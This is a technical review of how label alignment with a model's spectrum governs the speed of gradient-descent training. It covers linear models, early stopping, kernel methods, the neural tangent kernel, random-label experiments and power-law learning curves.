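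The size of the errors is often unknown. In 1992 Hansen argued for using a graph, now called the L-curve, that doesn't require an estimate of it. *The Use of the L-Curve in the Regularization of Discrete Ill-Posed Problems* (Hansen and O'Leary, 1993) defines the L-curve as a plot of the size of the solution against the size of the residual, with one point for each setting of the method. For gradient descent, the setting is the number of steps.

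On logarithmic axes, the plot is often shaped like an L. Along the flat part, the residual shrinks while the solution hardly grows, as in a fast phase. Along the steep part, the solution grows a lot for a small improvement in fit, as in a slow phase. The corner between them is the point of greatest curvature, where the error from filtering out too much signal roughly balances the error from letting in noise. In Hansen's tests on ridge regression, choosing the corner always filtered somewhat too much, but it never produced the very large errors that a rival method, generalised cross-validation, occasionally did.

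### Learning time in a single linear unit

Around 1990, several researchers applied the same mathematics to neural networks simple enough to solve exactly. In *Eigenvalues of covariance matrices*, Le Cun, Kanter and Solla (1991) calculated how long a single linear unit takes to learn. Their conference paper, *Second Order Properties of Error Surfaces*, gives the details. When the loss is averaged over p examples, the relevant eigenvalues are those of the inputs' covariance matrix, λ_i = σ_i²/p. With a learning rate of η = 1/λ_max, the slowest direction takes on the order of λ_max/λ_min steps.

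To find this ratio, Le Cun and colleagues assumed that the inputs are independent of each other, with a common mean m and variance v. They let N and p grow together with α = p/N fixed. If m = 0, the nonzero eigenvalues then fill the interval from v(1 − √α)²/α to v(1 + √α)²/α. Each step uses all the examples, so they multiplied the number of steps by α to get the learning time:

α(1 + √α)²/(1 − √α)²

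This is infinite at α = 1, where there are as many examples as inputs and the smallest eigenvalue approaches zero. It falls to 68 at α = 2 and reaches its minimum of 34 at α ≈ 5.8. In simulations with 100 inputs, learning was slowest at α = 1 and fastest between 4 and 5. There is a best training-set size because the number of steps keeps falling as α increases, but each pass through the data takes more computation.

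Krogh and Hertz (1990), in *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons*, found the same slowdown in a linear model trained to imitate another linear model. Its relaxation time is proportional to 1/(1 − √α)², which also diverges at α = 1.

If the N inputs have a nonzero mean m and variance v, an additional eigenvalue of about Nm² + v appears. With 100 inputs, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a very large number of examples, the top eigenvalue is about 25 and the others are about 0.083, so the slowest directions take around 300 steps. Subtracting the mean from each input removes the large eigenvalue, and a single step can then fit every direction. Le Cun and colleagues used this to explain why networks train faster with activation functions that are symmetric around zero. They extended the result to networks with several layers by treating each unit as if it had its own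 local loss, which is a plausible argument but not a proof.

Labels matter little in this theory because the learning time depends only on the slowest direction. The simulations used random target weights with the same typical size in every direction, so the label energies are proportional to σ_i² on average, and the labels are moderately aligned by construction. Real inputs tend to be correlated, and Le Cun and colleagues warned that this could produce a quite different spectrum.

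### When a linear network should stop

Baldi and Chauvin (1991), in *Temporal evolution of generalization during learning in linear networks*, studied how the error on separate validation examples changes as networks with n inputs and n outputs learn by gradient descent on the squared error. They found that this validation error depends critically on the initial weights and the noise. Under certain simple assumptions, it has a single minimum if the initial weights are small enough, so there is one best time to stop training. Chauvin (1990), in *Generalization Dynamics in LMS Trained Linear Networks*, had found in a simple linear case that the error can go up and down repeatedly during long training.

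The filter factors help to explain both outcomes. Suppose that training starts from zero, that the exact projection on direction i is c_i, and that the noise there has variance s². The expected squared error on that direction is proportional to

(1 − f_i)²c_i² + f_i²s²

The first term is signal that the model has yet to learn, and the second is noise that it has learned. The sum is smallest when f_i = c_i²/(c_i² + s²), which for small steps happens at

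t_i = ln(1 + c_i²/s²)/(ησ_i²)

Each direction therefore has its own best stopping time, but gradient descent has to stop on all of them at once. Alignment affects how bad this compromise is. With s = 0.1 and η = 0.01, the best times for the four weaker directions in the table lie between about 40 and 200 steps for the passing labels. For the failing labels they range from about 80 to 36,000 steps, so any single stopping time is far from the best one for at least one direction.

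If gradient descent starts from other weights, a weight may begin close to its true value and then move away as it fits the noise. When this happens along several directions at different speeds, the total error can have more than one minimum.

### Early stopping for kernel methods

In kernel methods there can be infinitely many features, so the eigenvalues may keep shrinking towards zero without end. Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto (2007), in *On Early Stopping in Gradient Descent Learning*, compared two runs of gradient descent from zero. One trains on n random examples, and the other is an imaginary run that trains on the entire distribution of data and so converges to the true function. The imaginary run's distance from the true function (the bias) shrinks over time, while the gap between the two runs can grow.

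The bound on the bias assumes that the true function's coefficient on eigenfunction i has the form λ_i^r g_i, where λ_i is the eigenvalue, r > 0, and the squares of the g_i add up to at most R². This is a label alignment assumption, and a larger r makes it stronger. With r = 1/2 it becomes the Picard condition, because it then limits the sum of the squared coefficients, each divided by its eigenvalue.

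The bound on the bias follows in two steps. After t steps with a constant step size η, the error left on eigenfunction i is at most exp(−ηλ_i t)λ_i^r |g_i|. As a function of λ_i, the factor in front of |g_i| is largest at λ_i = r/(ηt), so the total bias is at most R(r/(eηt))^r. It therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^r. Yao and colleagues also proved that, with high probability, the gap between the two runs is at most a constant times t/√n. Balancing the two bounds gives a stopping time of

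t* = n^(1/(2r+2)), with an error of order n^(−r/(2r+2))

For 10,000 examples, the rule stops after 22 steps if r = 1/2 and after 5 if r = 2. The error bound shrinks as n^(−1/6) in the first case and n^(−1/3) in the second, so better-aligned targets need less training and fewer examples. The rule is hard to apply because r depends on the function being learned, which is unknown. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are somewhat loose. The best achievable rate is thought to be n^(−r/(2r + 1)).

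The theory covers values of r below 1/2, for which there may be no solution of finite size. Without one, we couldn't solve an inverse problem, where the goal is to recover the weights, but learning requires only good predictions, and these can converge to the true function while the weights grow without limit.

### How few directions gradient descent reaches

Ma and Belkin (2017), in *Diving into the shallows*, doubted that classification labels satisfy this assumption. They defined the computational reach of gradient descent as the set of targets it can fit to a given relative accuracy in t steps. With η = 1/λ₁, about a third or more of a target's energy in directions with eigenvalues below λ₁/(2t) remains unfitted after t steps, so a target is within reach only if it has very little energy in those directions.

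For smooth kernels such as the Gaussian, the eigenvalues fall almost exponentially, so extra steps let gradient descent fit few new directions. Ma and Belkin estimated that it can fit about log t directions in t steps, although this number grows faster when the data have many dimensions. They proved that if gradient descent can approximate a function to any accuracy ε in a number of steps polynomial in 1/ε, the function's i-th coefficient must shrink faster than any power of 1/i. Under another mild condition, the function must also be infinitely differentiable.

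The main example is a simple two-class problem, a function on a circle that equals +1 on one half and −1 on the other. The kernel's eigenfunctions are sines and cosines, and the eigenvalue for frequency k is exp(−k²s), where s sets the kernel's width. The step function contains only odd frequencies, with 81% of its energy at frequency 1, 9% at frequency 3 and 3% at frequency 5. With s = 0.5 and η = 1, about 11% of the loss remains after 100 steps and 7% after a million, and frequency 7 has a time constant of 44 billion steps.

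The coefficients of the step function shrink only as 1/k, which is too slow to satisfy the assumption of Yao and colleagues for any positive r. Ma and Belkin argued that real classes also have sharp boundaries, so smooth kernels are a poor match for their labels. As evidence, they trained a kernel model on 10,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The test error was 7.6% after 80 steps, 3.3% after 1,280 and 2.4% after 10,240, before rising slightly to 2.5% after 81,920. The later steps evidently fitted useful information about the digits as well as noise. They also required a lot of computation, since running as many steps as there are examples takes about as much computation as solving the equations directly.

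These training curves suggest that some useful label energy lies on weak directions, but they don't show how much each direction carries. In a gravity survey, there is a physical reason to expect good alignment. The error-free measurements are Φ times the actual masses, so their projection on u_i is σ_i times a component of the masses, and the blurring makes the projections small where σ_i is small. Image labels come from people who look at pictures, and no comparable process ties them to a particular set of features. The early analyses used random target weights, an assumed degree of smoothness or an idealised class boundary. None of them used measurements to explain why real labels should align with the strong directions of a learned or hand-built representation.

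## Does the same rule govern neural networks trained on real labels?

A neural network can learn random labels, but it takes longer than learning the true ones. For very wide networks, the convergence formula for linear models explains the delay. True labels have most of their energy in the strong singular directions, which gradient descent fits fastest, while the energy of random labels is spread almost evenly over all directions. A 2019 theorem makes this precise for one type of network, and experiments on small sets of images agree with it. Few experiments have tested this directly on larger models.

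### The random-label puzzle

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with classes drawn at random. They trained several standard networks on these labels without changing any settings. A small version of the image-recognition network Inception learned 100% of the random training labels, and a plain network with one hidden layer of 512 units learned 99.3%. Accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images was about 10%, no better than guessing. On ImageNet, which has about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, Inception learned 95.2% of the random labels.

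The experiment is best known as a puzzle about generalisation, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still discusses it as one. According to classical theory, a model flexible enough to memorise noise should do badly on new data, yet the same networks do well on new images when trained on true labels.

Random labels also took longer to learn than real ones, though only by what Zhang and colleagues call "a small constant factor", and the delay grew with the share of labels they randomised. The images and the network were the same in every run, so the labels must account for the difference. The first convergence proofs for wide networks couldn't explain it, because their bounds depended on the smallest eigenvalue of a kernel matrix and gave the same speed for all labels.

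### How a wide network becomes a linear model

The output f(x; w) of a network is usually a complicated function of its weights w. Close to the initial weights w₀, however, a first-order expansion approximates it:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀)·(w − w₀)

Here ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The right-hand side is linear in the weight change w − w₀, and the entries of the gradient serve as the features. Stacking the gradients of all n training examples gives a representation matrix Φ with one column per weight. Its kernel matrix K = ΦΦᵀ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). The entry of K for two examples measures how much a small training step on one changes the prediction for the other.

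If the gradients stay constant during training, the convergence formula applies, with the initial residual f(w₀) − y in place of −y. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced the NTK in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) and proved that it stays constant in the limit of infinite width. Lee, Xiao and colleagues showed in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019) that networks of any depth follow the linear model in this limit. They also found that real networks of practical size closely match their linearised versions.

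A network with one hidden layer shows why width has this effect. Suppose that it has m hidden units and the output

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_r a_r max(0, w_r·x)

where w_r holds the incoming weights of unit r, and a_r is a fixed outgoing weight of +1 or −1. The function max(0, ·) is called a ReLU. A unit is active on an example if w_r·x is positive. The gradient with respect to w_r is a_r x/√m if the unit is active and zero if it isn't, so the features change only when a unit switches on or off.

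The m units fit the labels together, so each one has to move only a distance proportional to 1/√m. A unit can switch between active and inactive on an example x only if w_r·x started within about that distance of zero. As the network gets wider, the share of units that switch therefore shrinks towards zero, and so does the change in the kernel.

For inputs of length one, the infinitely wide version of this network has a simple kernel. The entry for two examples at an angle θ is

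K_jk = cos θ · (π − θ)/(2π)

The first factor is the inner product of the two inputs, and the second is the probability that a random unit is active on both. The entry is 1/2 for an example with itself and 0 for two perpendicular examples.

### The theorem for two-layer networks

Arora and colleagues proved that gradient descent on this network follows the linear formula closely. They fixed the outgoing weights and trained the incoming ones on the squared loss, using all the examples at every step. With λ_i and u_i the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the infinite-width kernel K, the length of the residual z_t after t steps is

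‖z_t‖ = √( Σ (1 − ηλ_i)^(2t) (u_i·y)² ) ± ε

This holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ over the random initial weights. The kernel depends only on the inputs, so its eigenvalues are the same for true and random labels on the same images. Only the label energies (u_i·y)² differ, and anyone can calculate them before training.

The proof compares the network's predictions f_t with an imaginary sequence g_t that starts at zero and obeys the linear rule exactly:

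g_{t+1} = g_t − ηK(g_t − y)

Its error after t steps is the square root in the theorem, so it remains to show that f_t stays close to g_t.

The first step is to bound how far each hidden unit can move. An earlier theorem by Du and co-authors shows that the loss shrinks by at least a constant fraction per step. The updates therefore have a finite sum, and no unit moves further than 4√n‖z₀‖/(λ_min√m), where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of K.

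Few units therefore switch on or off, and the network's kernel stays close to its initial value. This initial kernel is an average over m random units, so it is close to K when m is large. Each actual update then equals the linear update plus a small error proportional to the current residual.

Finally, Arora and colleagues add up these errors over the whole run. Later steps shrink the earlier errors, so the total is at most a constant times n^(7/2)/(√m λ_min² κδ²), where κ is the standard deviation of the initial weights. Requiring this bound to be at most ε and solving for m gives the width in the theorem.

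### What the assumptions exclude

The theorem needs inputs of length one, labels between −1 and 1, and a positive λ_min. It also requires, up to constant factors,

- small initial weights, κ ≤ εδ/√n;
- a small step size, η ≤ λ_min/n²;
- a large width, m ≥ n⁷/(λ_min⁴ κ² δ⁴ ε²).

The condition on λ_min rules out two copies of the same image, and near-copies make λ_min very small. The necessary width grows as 1/λ_min⁴, so halving λ_min makes it 16 times as large.

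Small initial weights keep the network's first predictions near zero, so the residual starts close to −y. But they also put every unit closer to its switching point, so the network has to be wider to keep the kernel nearly constant. If κ is as large as the first condition allows, the required width becomes n⁸/(λ_min⁴ δ⁶ ε⁴). Following the slow phase until the residual is ten times smaller then takes a network 10,000 times as wide. For any given width, the theorem gives little information about training after the residual falls below ε.

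With 10,000 examples, n⁷ alone is 10²⁸, far beyond any network anyone could build. The step size η must also be tiny, at most about 5 × 10⁻⁹, because the eigenvalues of K average 1/2 and so λ_min is at most 1/2. Even the strongest direction would then take at least 40,000 steps to lose most of its error.

The theorem also doesn't cover the networks in which Zhang and colleagues found the puzzle. They trained all the layers of much narrower networks on small random batches of images. For such networks, the linear formula is a hypothesis that experiments have to test.

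### True, random and worst-case labels

Arora and colleagues ran experiments far outside the theorem's conditions, with 10,000 hidden units, a step size of 0.001 and initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.01. They took 10,000 training images from the first two classes of MNIST (zeros and ones) and the same number from the first two classes of CIFAR. Each image was a vector with norm 1, labeled +1 or −1.

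The network was trained on three label vectors for each dataset: the true labels, random labels, and the eigenvector of K with the smallest eigenvalue. The third is the worst case because it puts all the label energy on the weakest direction.

On both datasets, the training loss fell fastest with the true labels, more slowly with the random ones and extremely slowly with the worst-case ones. The label projections explain this order. The eigenvalues of K decay quickly, and in both cases the true labels had large projections on the top eigenvectors, while the projections of the random labels were nearly uniform.

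The worst-case labels make the evidence more convincing than a comparison of true and random labels alone. Random labels differ from true ones in many ways, and almost any theory of learning would predict that they are harder to learn. The worst-case labels come from the kernel formula, which uses only the images, and the network learned them slowly, as predicted. But Arora and colleagues compared the curves only qualitatively, so the experiment supports the order of the speeds more than the exact formula. Each dataset also had only two classes, and zeros and ones are among the easiest digits to tell apart.

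### Why random labels spread evenly

Take any direction u with entries q₁, …, q_n, and let each label y_j be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The label energy along u is

(u·y)² = Σ_j q_j² y_j² + Σ_{j≠k} q_j q_k y_j y_k

The first sum is always 1 because y_j² = 1 and u has length one. The second sum averages to zero because the labels are independent. Each direction therefore receives one unit of energy on average, whatever its eigenvalue. About a third of directions receive more than 1, and one in twenty receive more than 3.8. With 10,000 examples, the ten strongest directions together receive about 0.1% of the total.

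If the angle between two images is 10 degrees, the infinite-width kernel has eigenvalue 0.965 for the sum direction, (1, 1)/√2, and 0.035 for the difference direction, (1, −1)/√2. Equal labels put all their energy on the sum direction, while opposite labels put it all on the difference direction, which gradient descent fits about 28 times more slowly. Random labels are equal half the time, so on average they split their energy evenly between the two. Marreddy and Liu (2026), in *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime*, use such a pair to explain why real labels have little energy on weak directions. Similar inputs tend to have similar labels, and a weak direction often contrasts inputs that are nearly the same.

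The even spread also limits how fast a network can learn random labels, whatever the images. The average eigenvalue of K is 1/2, so under the linear formula, t steps remove on average at most a fraction ηt of the loss. With the experiments' step size of 0.001, ten steps remove at most 1% on average, and removing an average of 90% takes at least 900 steps. In comparison, ten steps remove 88% of the energy on a direction with an eigenvalue of 100.

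For partly random labels, the energies are a mixture. If we redraw each label at random with probability p, the expected energy on u_i becomes

(1 − p)² (u_i·y)² + p(2 − p)

With p = 0.2, only about a tenth of the labels are wrong, but 36% of the energy is spread evenly over all directions. With p = 0.5, that share of the energy rises to 75%. The slow phase therefore starts from a higher loss as p grows, which is consistent with the longer delays that Zhang and colleagues observed.

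They also found that networks began to fit images of random pixels sooner than real images with random labels. They suggested that this happens because random images are more separated from one another than photographs of the same class. The kernel supports this explanation. If all the inputs were perpendicular, every eigenvalue would be 1/2 and there would be no weak directions. For a given average eigenvalue, this is the best case for fitting random labels.

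In their experiments with random labels, Inception's loss took a while to start falling and then fell quickly. The linear formula can't reproduce this delay, because with fixed features and small steps the loss always falls fastest at the beginning, however the label energy is distributed. The random batches may have contributed to the delay, but a more likely reason is that the network's features were changing as it trained.

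*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) gives further evidence of such changes. It repeats the random-label experiment with plain, image and sequence networks. The weight matrices of the inner layers had low rank after training on true labels and much higher rank after training on random ones. In the fixed-feature regime, the labels do not affect the kernel, so a difference in what the layers learn could not affect the speed of training.

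### Alignment in raw pixels

Imani and colleagues made a similar comparison without a network. They used 5,000 images from each of the first two classes of MNIST, with the raw pixels as features, and calculated the label energy on each left singular vector. The true labels had large energies on the top few singular vectors and much smaller energies on those with small singular values. Shuffling the labels among the images made the energies roughly uniform.

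Some of the alignment that Arora and colleagues found is therefore already present in the images. The direction in which these digits vary most also predicts their class well, so even a linear model trained on the pixels would remove much of its error in the fast phase.

A linear model on raw pixels cannot fit every set of labels that the wide network can. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the linear model has at most 784 directions for 10,000 examples. On average, it can fit less than 8% of the energy of random labels, however long it trains. The wide network's kernel has 10,000 positive eigenvalues as long as no two images are the same, so it can fit any labels, including random ones. Fitting random labels takes the network a long time because the extra directions have small eigenvalues.

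### Tests in 2025 and 2026

The experiments of 2019 to 2022 are early evidence from small, easy problems. Marreddy and Liu ran the most direct recent test, using networks with five hidden layers and networks with five convolutional layers. Their datasets included Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ten classes of Tiny ImageNet. They calculated each network's kernel directly instead of relying on the infinite-width formula. Label energy fell along with the eigenvalue through most of the spectrum, roughly as a power law, and this pattern persisted during training.

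They also compared training curves on 1,000 images with two theoretical predictions. The older bound, which uses only the smallest eigenvalue, stayed almost flat while the real loss fell quickly. A formula that uses the whole spectrum of the initial kernel followed the real curve closely. This formula estimates the initial error along each direction from that direction's eigenvalue, so the comparison tests both the linear dynamics and this estimate.

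These runs lasted 200 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, too short for directions with eigenvalues below about 0.5 to lose most of their error. They therefore provide more evidence about the fast phase than about the slow one. The label energies come from batches of 100 images, because small eigenvalues are hard to calculate precisely, and the spectrum of a full training set could differ.

Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, measured label energies on individual kernel eigenvectors in a four-layer network and a small vision transformer, both trained on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. At the end of training, the labels had much more energy on the top 20 eigenvectors than on later ones. Larger learning rates shifted more of the energy towards the top eigenvectors, and they had the same effect in language transformers. These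 measurements show that the labels are well aligned with the kernels of trained networks, but they don't test a prediction made from the initial kernel, because the kernel changed during training.

Fine-tuning usually keeps a language model's weights close to their pretrained values, which makes linear behaviour plausible but doesn't guarantee it. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) note in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* that earlier work by Malladi and co-authors found kernel-like behaviour in only some cases. The 2026 paper therefore adds a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights and proves a bound on how far the model can then drift from its linearised version.

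Their experiments used RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million weights, and LoRA, a method that trains small additions to its weight matrices. Before training, they calculated the NTK on 32 examples from each of four tasks, along with its condition number (largest over smallest eigenvalue, with a small constant added to both). In one set of runs, the task of judging whether sentences are grammatical had the highest condition number, 2,320, and the highest training loss after ten passes through the data, 0.51. The match was imperfect, though, because Yelp reviews had a higher condition number than film reviews (39 versus 9.6) but a lower loss (0.29 versus 0.36).

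*A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) measures how quickly the NTK eigenvalues decay on 100 examples from each of six language tasks. Among the three classification tasks, those with faster decay needed fewer training examples. In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Lin (2025) found that the top NTK directions in Gemma-3-270M, a small language model, matched grammatical features such as parts of speech better than the main directions of the model's activations did.

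The condition number and the decay rate depend only on the kernel, so shuffling the labels would not change them at the start of fine-tuning. They therefore can't show whether alignment makes true labels faster to learn. A direct test would be to fine-tune the same language model on the same texts, once with true labels and once with shuffled labels, and compare both training curves with predictions from the initial label energies.

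## What does the training curve look like when the spectrum has no gap?

Without a gap in the spectrum, training slows continuously, and the loss often falls as a power of the number of steps. Many measured spectra have no gap. Velikanov and Yarotsky (2021), in *Explicit loss asymptotics in the gradient descent training of neural networks*, found that the NTK eigenvalues for MNIST digits fall roughly as i^(−1.35), where i is an eigenvalue's rank by size. *Stochastic Optimization Under Power-Law Spectra* (2026) fits a power law to the features of a small transformer language model in which only the final linear layer is trainable.

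### From two exponents to a learning curve

Suppose that the eigenvalues and the label energies both follow power laws:

λ_i = i^(−q) and (u_i·y)² = λ_i^α = i^(−qα)

The exponent q sets how quickly the spectrum decays, and α sets how closely the label energy follows it. α is 0 for random labels and larger for better-aligned ones. We need qα > 1; otherwise the total energy would grow without limit as the number of directions increases.

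With small steps, the loss after t steps is the sum of exp(−2ηλ_i t)(u_i·y)² over all directions. The exponential is close to 0 where ηλ_i t is much larger than 1 and close to 1 where it is much smaller. The boundary lies where ηt · i^(−q) = 1, so gradient descent has fitted the directions up to about

i ≈ (ηt)^(1/q)

and has hardly touched the rest. The remaining loss is roughly the label energy beyond this boundary. Beyond direction k, the energies i^(−qα) add up to about k^(1−qα)/(qα − 1). Substituting k = (ηt)^(1/q) gives

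remaining loss ∝ (ηt)^(−p), where p = α − 1/q

Using the exact exponential instead of a sharp boundary changes the constant but not the exponent. On logarithmic axes the curve is a straight line with slope −p.

A single direction loses the same fraction of its remaining loss at every step, but under the power law, step t removes about p/t of the remaining loss. With p = 1/2, that is about 5% at step 10 and 0.05% at step 1,000. If the step size changes during training, the sum of the step sizes so far replaces ηt. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) uses such an "intrinsic time" and adds a separate term for the noise from training on small batches.

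### Two label vectors on one spectrum

Let q = 2 and η = 1, and compare labels with α = 1 and α = 2. The exponents p are then 1/2 and 3/2. The table gives the share of the initial loss that remains, calculated from the full sum.

| Steps | Loss left, α = 1 | Loss left, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 12% | 0.42% |
| 100 | 3.8% | 0.014% |
| 1,000 | 1.2% | 0.00046% |
| 10,000 | 0.38% | 0.000014% |

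In both cases, gradient descent has fitted about 10 directions after 100 steps and about 100 after 10,000. The curves differ only because the labels have different amounts of energy on the directions not yet fitted. Cutting the loss tenfold takes 100 times as many steps with α = 1, but fewer than five times as many with α = 2.

Gradient descent fits random labels much more slowly on the same spectrum. With 10,000 examples, it removes only about 2.5% of their energy in 10,000 steps, because the 100 or so directions it has fitted are a small part of the total.

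### Why a finite dataset ends the power law

The loss follows a power law only while weaker directions remain to be learned, and n examples provide at most n directions. The boundary between learned and unlearned directions reaches the weakest one after about n^q/η steps, which is 1/(ηλ_min). After that, the weakest directions dominate the loss, which decays exponentially again. Velikanov and Yarotsky (2022), in *Tight Convergence Rate Bounds for Optimization Under Power Law Spectral Conditions*, estimate the same end point for the power law when gradient descent uses a constant step size.

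With 1,000 examples in the α = 1 case, λ_min is one millionth. The loss is about 16% below the power-law prediction at step 10,000, about half the prediction at step 100,000, and less than a twentieth of it at step one million. After that, every million steps shrinks the loss at least 7.4-fold, whereas under the power law the second million would shrink it only 1.4-fold.

This final stage can come too late to matter. In a kernel regression on 30,000 MNIST images, Velikanov and Yarotsky found that the loss under gradient descent followed a single power law until roughly step 100,000.

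### Where the exponents come from

The 2021 paper derives both exponents for wide ReLU networks from the shape of the NTK. As two inputs move apart, this kernel falls in proportion to the distance between them, so it has a kink where the inputs coincide. The kink determines the small eigenvalues. In d dimensions, the eigenvalue of a wave-like pattern with frequency k falls as k^(−(d+1)), while the number of patterns with frequencies up to k grows as k^d. The i-th pattern therefore has a frequency of about i^(1/d), which gives

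q = 1 + 1/d

The label exponent α depends on the target. If the target is 1 inside a region and 0 outside, the energy above frequency k falls as 1/k, so the energy beyond the i-th direction falls as i^(−1/d). This gives α = 1 in any number of dimensions, and the loss falls as t^(−1/(d+1)). Targets generated by a random wide ReLU network are smoother, with α = (d+3)/(d+1), and the loss falls as t^(−3/(d+1)).

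Velikanov and Yarotsky checked these predictions on 10,000 artificial points in two and four dimensions, using a network with 3,000 hidden units. The measured eigenvalues, label energies and losses followed the predicted lines. The theory assumes that the data fill the d-dimensional space smoothly, but images don't. With d = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, the theory would predict an exponent of 1/785 and therefore almost no learning.

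On MNIST, the paper measures the exponents instead. The energy beyond the i-th direction falls as i^(−0.33), so the predicted loss exponent is 0.33/1.35 ≈ 0.24, close to the fitted value of 0.26. In the notation used here, α is 0.99, almost exactly the value for a sharp class boundary. With a loss exponent of 0.26, reducing the loss tenfold takes about 7,000 times as many steps.

An exponent this small also means that the labels fail the Picard condition, which holds for these power laws only if p > 1. When p is below 1, the squared length of the weights grows as t^(1−p). On MNIST, the weights become about 26 times as long while the loss shrinks tenfold. The standard guarantee that the loss falls at least as fast as 1/t is of little use here, because the bound is proportional to the squared length of the exact solution.

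### Two alignment laws on CIFAR-10

Marreddy and Liu measured the exponent α directly. On CIFAR-10, label energy scales as λ_i², and the energy of the initial residual scales as λ_i. Both laws hold for a plain network and an image network, except in the top few directions.

The two laws differ because a randomly initialised network starts with nonzero predictions. Gradient descent has to remove the initial residual f(w₀) − y, so the residual's exponent governs the learning curve. If both laws held across a full spectrum with q = 1.35, the loss would fall as t^(−0.26), compared with t^(−1.26) for a network whose initial predictions were zero. Gradient descent would then spend most of the slow phase removing the network's random initial predictions.

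Marreddy and Liu derive the exponent 2 from their example of two inputs separated by a small angle θ. Because of the kernel's kink, the weak direction's eigenvalue λ is proportional to θ. They assume that the labels are Lipschitz continuous, so the difference between two labels is at most a constant times the distance between the inputs. The label energy on the weak direction is (y₁ − y₂)²/2, so it is at most proportional to θ², and therefore to λ².

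They suggest that the residual behaves similarly because the untrained network is also a fairly smooth function. But that argument would give the residual an exponent of 2, and they observed 1. The result for random-network targets may explain the difference. A random network's outputs have α = (d+3)/(d+1), which is 1.5 for d = 3 and about 1.2 for d = 10. Where λ is small, the energy of these outputs outweighs label energy of order λ², so the random predictions dominate the residual.

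### The loss estimate and the iteration bound

If the initial residual has energy cλ_i on every direction, for some constant c, the convergence formula becomes

loss after t steps ≈ c Σ (1 − ηλ_i)^(2t) λ_i = c tr[(I − ηK)^(2t) K]

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's eigenvalues. Marreddy and Liu let each energy lie between (c − δ)λ_i and (c + δ)λ_i, and prove matching upper and lower bounds for wide enough networks, up to a small error. Their loss has an extra factor of 1/2. The labels affect the estimate only through the assumption about the residual, so the trace would be the same for shuffled labels.

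They then bound the number of steps needed to reach a loss of ε. If every eigenvalue lies between C₁i^(−q) and C₂i^(−q), with q > 1, and the initial loss is L₀, this number is at most

T = 1/(2ηC₁) · [(q − 1)ε/(2(c + δ)C₂) + n^(1−q)]^(−q/(q−1)) · log[4(c + δ)L₀/((c − δ)ε)]

The proof picks a cutoff direction beyond which the remaining energy is too small to matter, and then waits until gradient descent has fitted everything before it. For a very large dataset, T grows as

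ε^(−q/(q−1)) log(1/ε)/η

The power law gives the same exponent. At α = 1 the loss is proportional to (ηt)^(−(1−1/q)), so reaching loss ε takes time proportional to ε^(−q/(q−1))/η. The extra logarithm comes from treating every direction before the cutoff as if it were as slow as the last one.

The bound has the right exponent, but its constants are loose. With λ_i = i^(−2), c = 1, δ = 0, η = 0.1 and unlimited examples, the loss (including the factor of 1/2) falls from 0.82 to 0.01 in about 9,800 steps, while the bound is 1.16 million.

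Marreddy and Liu's bound improves on the older one only when the target ε is larger than about n^(1−q). With q = 1.35 and 50,000 examples, and ignoring constants, this threshold is about 0.02. Below it, the new bound is of order n^q log(1/ε)/η, the same as the old one. Marreddy and Liu say that their bound is better because a typical target, such as ε = 10^(−4), is much larger than λ_min. That target is larger than λ_min, which is about 5 × 10^(−7) in this example, but it is below the threshold.

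### How far the evidence for these laws goes

The spectra were measured on batches of 100 images, so they miss the much smaller eigenvalues of the full training set. The eigenvectors for those eigenvalues can contrast images that are much more alike, and applying the λ² law to them is an extrapolation.

Marreddy and Liu also report an exponent α of about 2 for MNIST labels, using batches of 100, but this value may not hold for larger samples. In the 2022 regression on 30,000 images, Velikanov and Yarotsky found q ≈ 1.37 and a loss exponent of 0.25, which implies α ≈ 1. With α = 2, the loss would have fallen as t^(−1.27). The comparison is not exact, because the two experiments used different networks and the regression's targets were the digits' numerical values. Sample size is still a likely cause of the difference, because a larger sample contains more pairs of similar images with different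 labels.

The theorem for many examples shows only that when one pair of inputs is very close, at least one small eigenvalue has small label energy. This does not determine what the training curve looks like when the spectrum has no gap. The proof shows that this eigenvalue is proportional to θ and that its label energy is at most of order θ². The energy can be far below that bound. If two nearly identical images have the same label, for instance, the energy on their difference direction can be zero.

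The proof is also hard to extend to a whole spectrum of small eigenvalues. It uses the inverse of the kernel matrix for the other n − 2 examples and treats the size of that inverse as constant. If those examples also include close pairs, the inverse can be very large, and the bound may no longer be small. The power law across most of the spectrum is therefore an empirical finding that the theorem makes plausible but does not prove.

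The convergence theorem assumes that the residual law holds in every direction, but the measurements depart from it in the top few. Those directions matter most at the beginning of training.

The loss estimate no longer includes λ_min, but the network width the theorem requires still depends on it. For L hidden layers, the required width grows as 1/λ_min^(6L+4), ignoring logarithmic factors. With five hidden layers the exponent is 34, so halving λ_min multiplies the required width by about 17 billion. The plain networks in the experiments had 512 units per layer and still closely matched the estimate, which is evidence that the formula works outside the theorem's conditions, at least over 200 steps.

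### The time axis of neural scaling laws

Neural scaling laws are empirical power laws that relate a model's loss to its size, its data and its training time. *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) explains the power law in training time with a linear model on random features. When neither data nor model size limits the loss, it falls as t^(−(a−1)/b), where b is the decay exponent of the eigenvalues and a is the decay exponent of the label energies. Since b = q and a = qα, this is the same law as before.

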